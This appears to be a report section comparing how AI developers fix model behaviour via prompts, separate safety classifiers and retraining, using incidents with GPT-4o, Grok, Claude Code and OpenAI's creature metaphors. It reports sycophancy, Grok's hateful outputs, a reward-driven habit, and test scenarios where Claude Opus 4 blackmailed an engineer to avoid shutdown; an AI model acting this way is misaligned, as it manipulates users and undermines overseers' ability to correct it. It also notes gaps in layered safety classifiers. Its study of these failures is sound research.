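The system prompt may have contributed to the problem as well as to the fix. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI as saying that the launch system message "had unintended behavior effects". The old prompt instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", while the new one instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". However, Willison later added that OpenAI had ruled out the "vibe" line as the cause, and that other observers believed it had been in the prompt for much longer. The evidence that training caused the problem is therefore stronger than the evidence that the prompt did. In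 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised longer-term changes to both training and the prompt.

OpenAI also changed its release process. It committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B results look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy.

### Prompt changes that went wrong

The most public failures from prompt changes involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

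At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, someone made another unauthorised change, and Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary or the name of a streaming service. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks on edits and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

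The ease of editing a prompt made this failure possible, since one person could change the answers that every user on X received.

Another failure followed within two months. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an xAI code update unexpectedly gave Grok outdated instructions. Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

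To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see what each part did. It blamed three instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduces from xAI's statement: to be unafraid of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. By xAI's account, these instructions led Grok to reinforce whatever views it found in a thread, including hate speech.

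ChatGPT's old prompt had a similar line about matching the user's tone, apparently without such results. An instruction's effect probably depends a good deal on the model and the rest of the prompt, so a developer can't assume that a line that worked in one system is safe in another.

Outsiders can't easily check xAI's explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different edit. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had updated Grok's public instructions to say it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Either or both edits could have contributed.

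Removing a bad instruction may not fully restore the old behaviour. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer after xAI removed the February instruction. The article suggests that further training or some other hidden control may be the cause. A change in the web pages and posts that Grok retrieves might also explain it.

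Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows that a prompt change can do harm even after it passes weeks of testing. In 2026 Anthropic was preparing Claude Code, its programming assistant, for a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Anthropic used training, prompting and product changes to shorten the output. A new line in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no problem in several weeks of internal tests and released the change on April 16.

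Anthropic was already investigating complaints about quality, and it removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, this time with a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. Small drops like this are hard to detect. If a model solves half its test tasks, a developer needs about 4,400 independent trials of each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point drop at the usual 5% significance level.

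Two other changes made the cause harder to find. In March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug had started deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. The three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline, even though none of them changed the model's weights.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every prompt change to Claude Code, for each model separately. It will gradually release any change that could make the model less capable. These precautions seem worthwhile, but they use up some of the time that steering was supposed to save.

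### A habit that spread through training

A fault caused by training can persist from one model to the next. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the tendency of OpenAI's models to use goblins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. The increase did not seem alarming until the tendency grew with GPT-5.4.

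The main source of the goblin mentions was ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which had its own system prompt and reward signal in training. Nerdy answers were 2.5% of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions, nearly 80 times as many per answer as the rest. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

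OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the prompt was absent. Some of the model's answers had also ended up in its training data, which probably reinforced the behavior.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it had the habit too. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against the habit to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool. This only suppresses the habit, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

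### How long the faults lasted

The table gives the time from the release of each change to the developer's first remedy.

| Change | Where the developer made it | Time to first remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Weights | 3 days | New prompt, then the old weights |
| Outdated instructions in Grok, July 2025 | Prompt | 16 hours | Bot disabled, code removed |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code, March 2026 | Setting | 34 days | Old default restored |
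| Length limit in Claude Code, April 2026 | Prompt | 4 days | Line removed |
| Creature metaphors, from GPT-5.1 | Weights | About 4 months | Personality retired and reward removed, then a prompt instruction for GPT-5.5 |

When the fault was in a prompt or a setting, nearly all the delay came from noticing it and deciding what to do, so better monitoring would have helped more than a faster way to make changes. The GPT-4o case suggests that retraining can also be reversed quickly if the developer has kept the old weights and notices the fault early. But by the time OpenAI understood the creature metaphors, it had built several models with the same reward, and no recent version was free of the habit.

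These cases can't show whether steering or retraining fails more often. There are only a few, and developers tend to publish an account only when users have already noticed a problem. Nobody outside the companies knows how many changes caused no trouble. If 4 of a developer's 100 prompt edits failed and 2 of its 5 retraining updates failed, prompt edits would have caused twice as many failures, but their failure rate would be 4%, compared with 40% for retraining.

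The explanations also come from the companies responsible, which have an interest in how the public sees the fault. The incidents had no control group either. OpenAI did not report releasing the same GPT-4o update without the thumbs-up signal, so how much the signal contributed is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's test of the length limit is better evidence about cause, because it compared the same models with and without that one line.

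### Safety rules that a separate model reads

For some safety rules, OpenAI can change a separate guard without changing the main model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that takes a written rule and a piece of content, reasons about how the rule applies and classifies the content. An ordinary safety classifier learns the rule only from thousands of examples that people have labelled under it, so a new rule requires new labels and another training run.

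With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI can change a rule faster than it could retrain a classifier, though it doesn't say how long either takes. It first had to train Safety Reasoner to apply written rules, using reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with human experts, but now it can add a rule just by writing new text. OpenAI often launches a model under strict rules and adjusts them as it learns the risks in practice.

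This flexibility takes a lot of compute. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. To reduce the load, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. In some cases OpenAI also runs the review in the background so that users don't have to wait.

Both measures have drawbacks. Safety Reasoner never checks content that the first classifier misses. A rule on a new subject may need a new first classifier, with its own labels and training. A background review may finish after the user has seen the answer.

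In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that work in the same way, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. In one internal test, an answer was correct only if the model applied several rules to the same text without a mistake. Both models did better on this test than GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's main models at the time, but slightly worse on ToxicChat, a public set of requests to a chatbot.

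OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer could therefore start with a written rule while examples are scarce and train a dedicated classifier once the rule has stopped changing and people have labelled enough content.

### Training on a constitution

Anthropic trains its most general objectives into the weights. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models, which explains the values it wants them to have and how to weigh those values when they conflict. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training. Claude models generate much of the training material, including conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers.

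*Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic's constitution for Claude has more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. Before Anthropic released the text, a user had persuaded Opus 4.5 to recite a document of this kind that was not in its prompt. This shows that the model had learned much of the wording in training, but a model can recite a principle without following it.

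Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* tests whether such training changes behaviour. The tests put a model in fictional situations where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 had done so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic thinks this happened mainly because its alignment training consisted mostly of chat and did not carry over to tool use.

Training on good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the same answers to include reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. It got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user, instead of the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail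 rate from 65% to 19%, although these texts were unrelated to the test situations. Models that behaved better than others at the start of reinforcement learning continued to do so throughout the run.

These experiments are better evidence than the accounts of incidents because they compare models trained on different data, although Anthropic ran them on its own models. They don't compare training a model on the constitution with putting the same text in a prompt. PolicyAlign made that kind of comparison, but for a much shorter rule. A good test score can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on situations like those in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those.

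Another reason Anthropic explains its rules is that narrow training often has broad effects. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a model always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person. The model might learn more generally to protect itself at the user's expense. The creature metaphors are a milder case of the same problem, since a reward meant for one personality affected the others.

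Askell and colleagues expect to revise Anthropic's constitution in important ways. Each revision will need new training data and another training run, so Anthropic would have to make any urgent change through the prompt or a separate guard.
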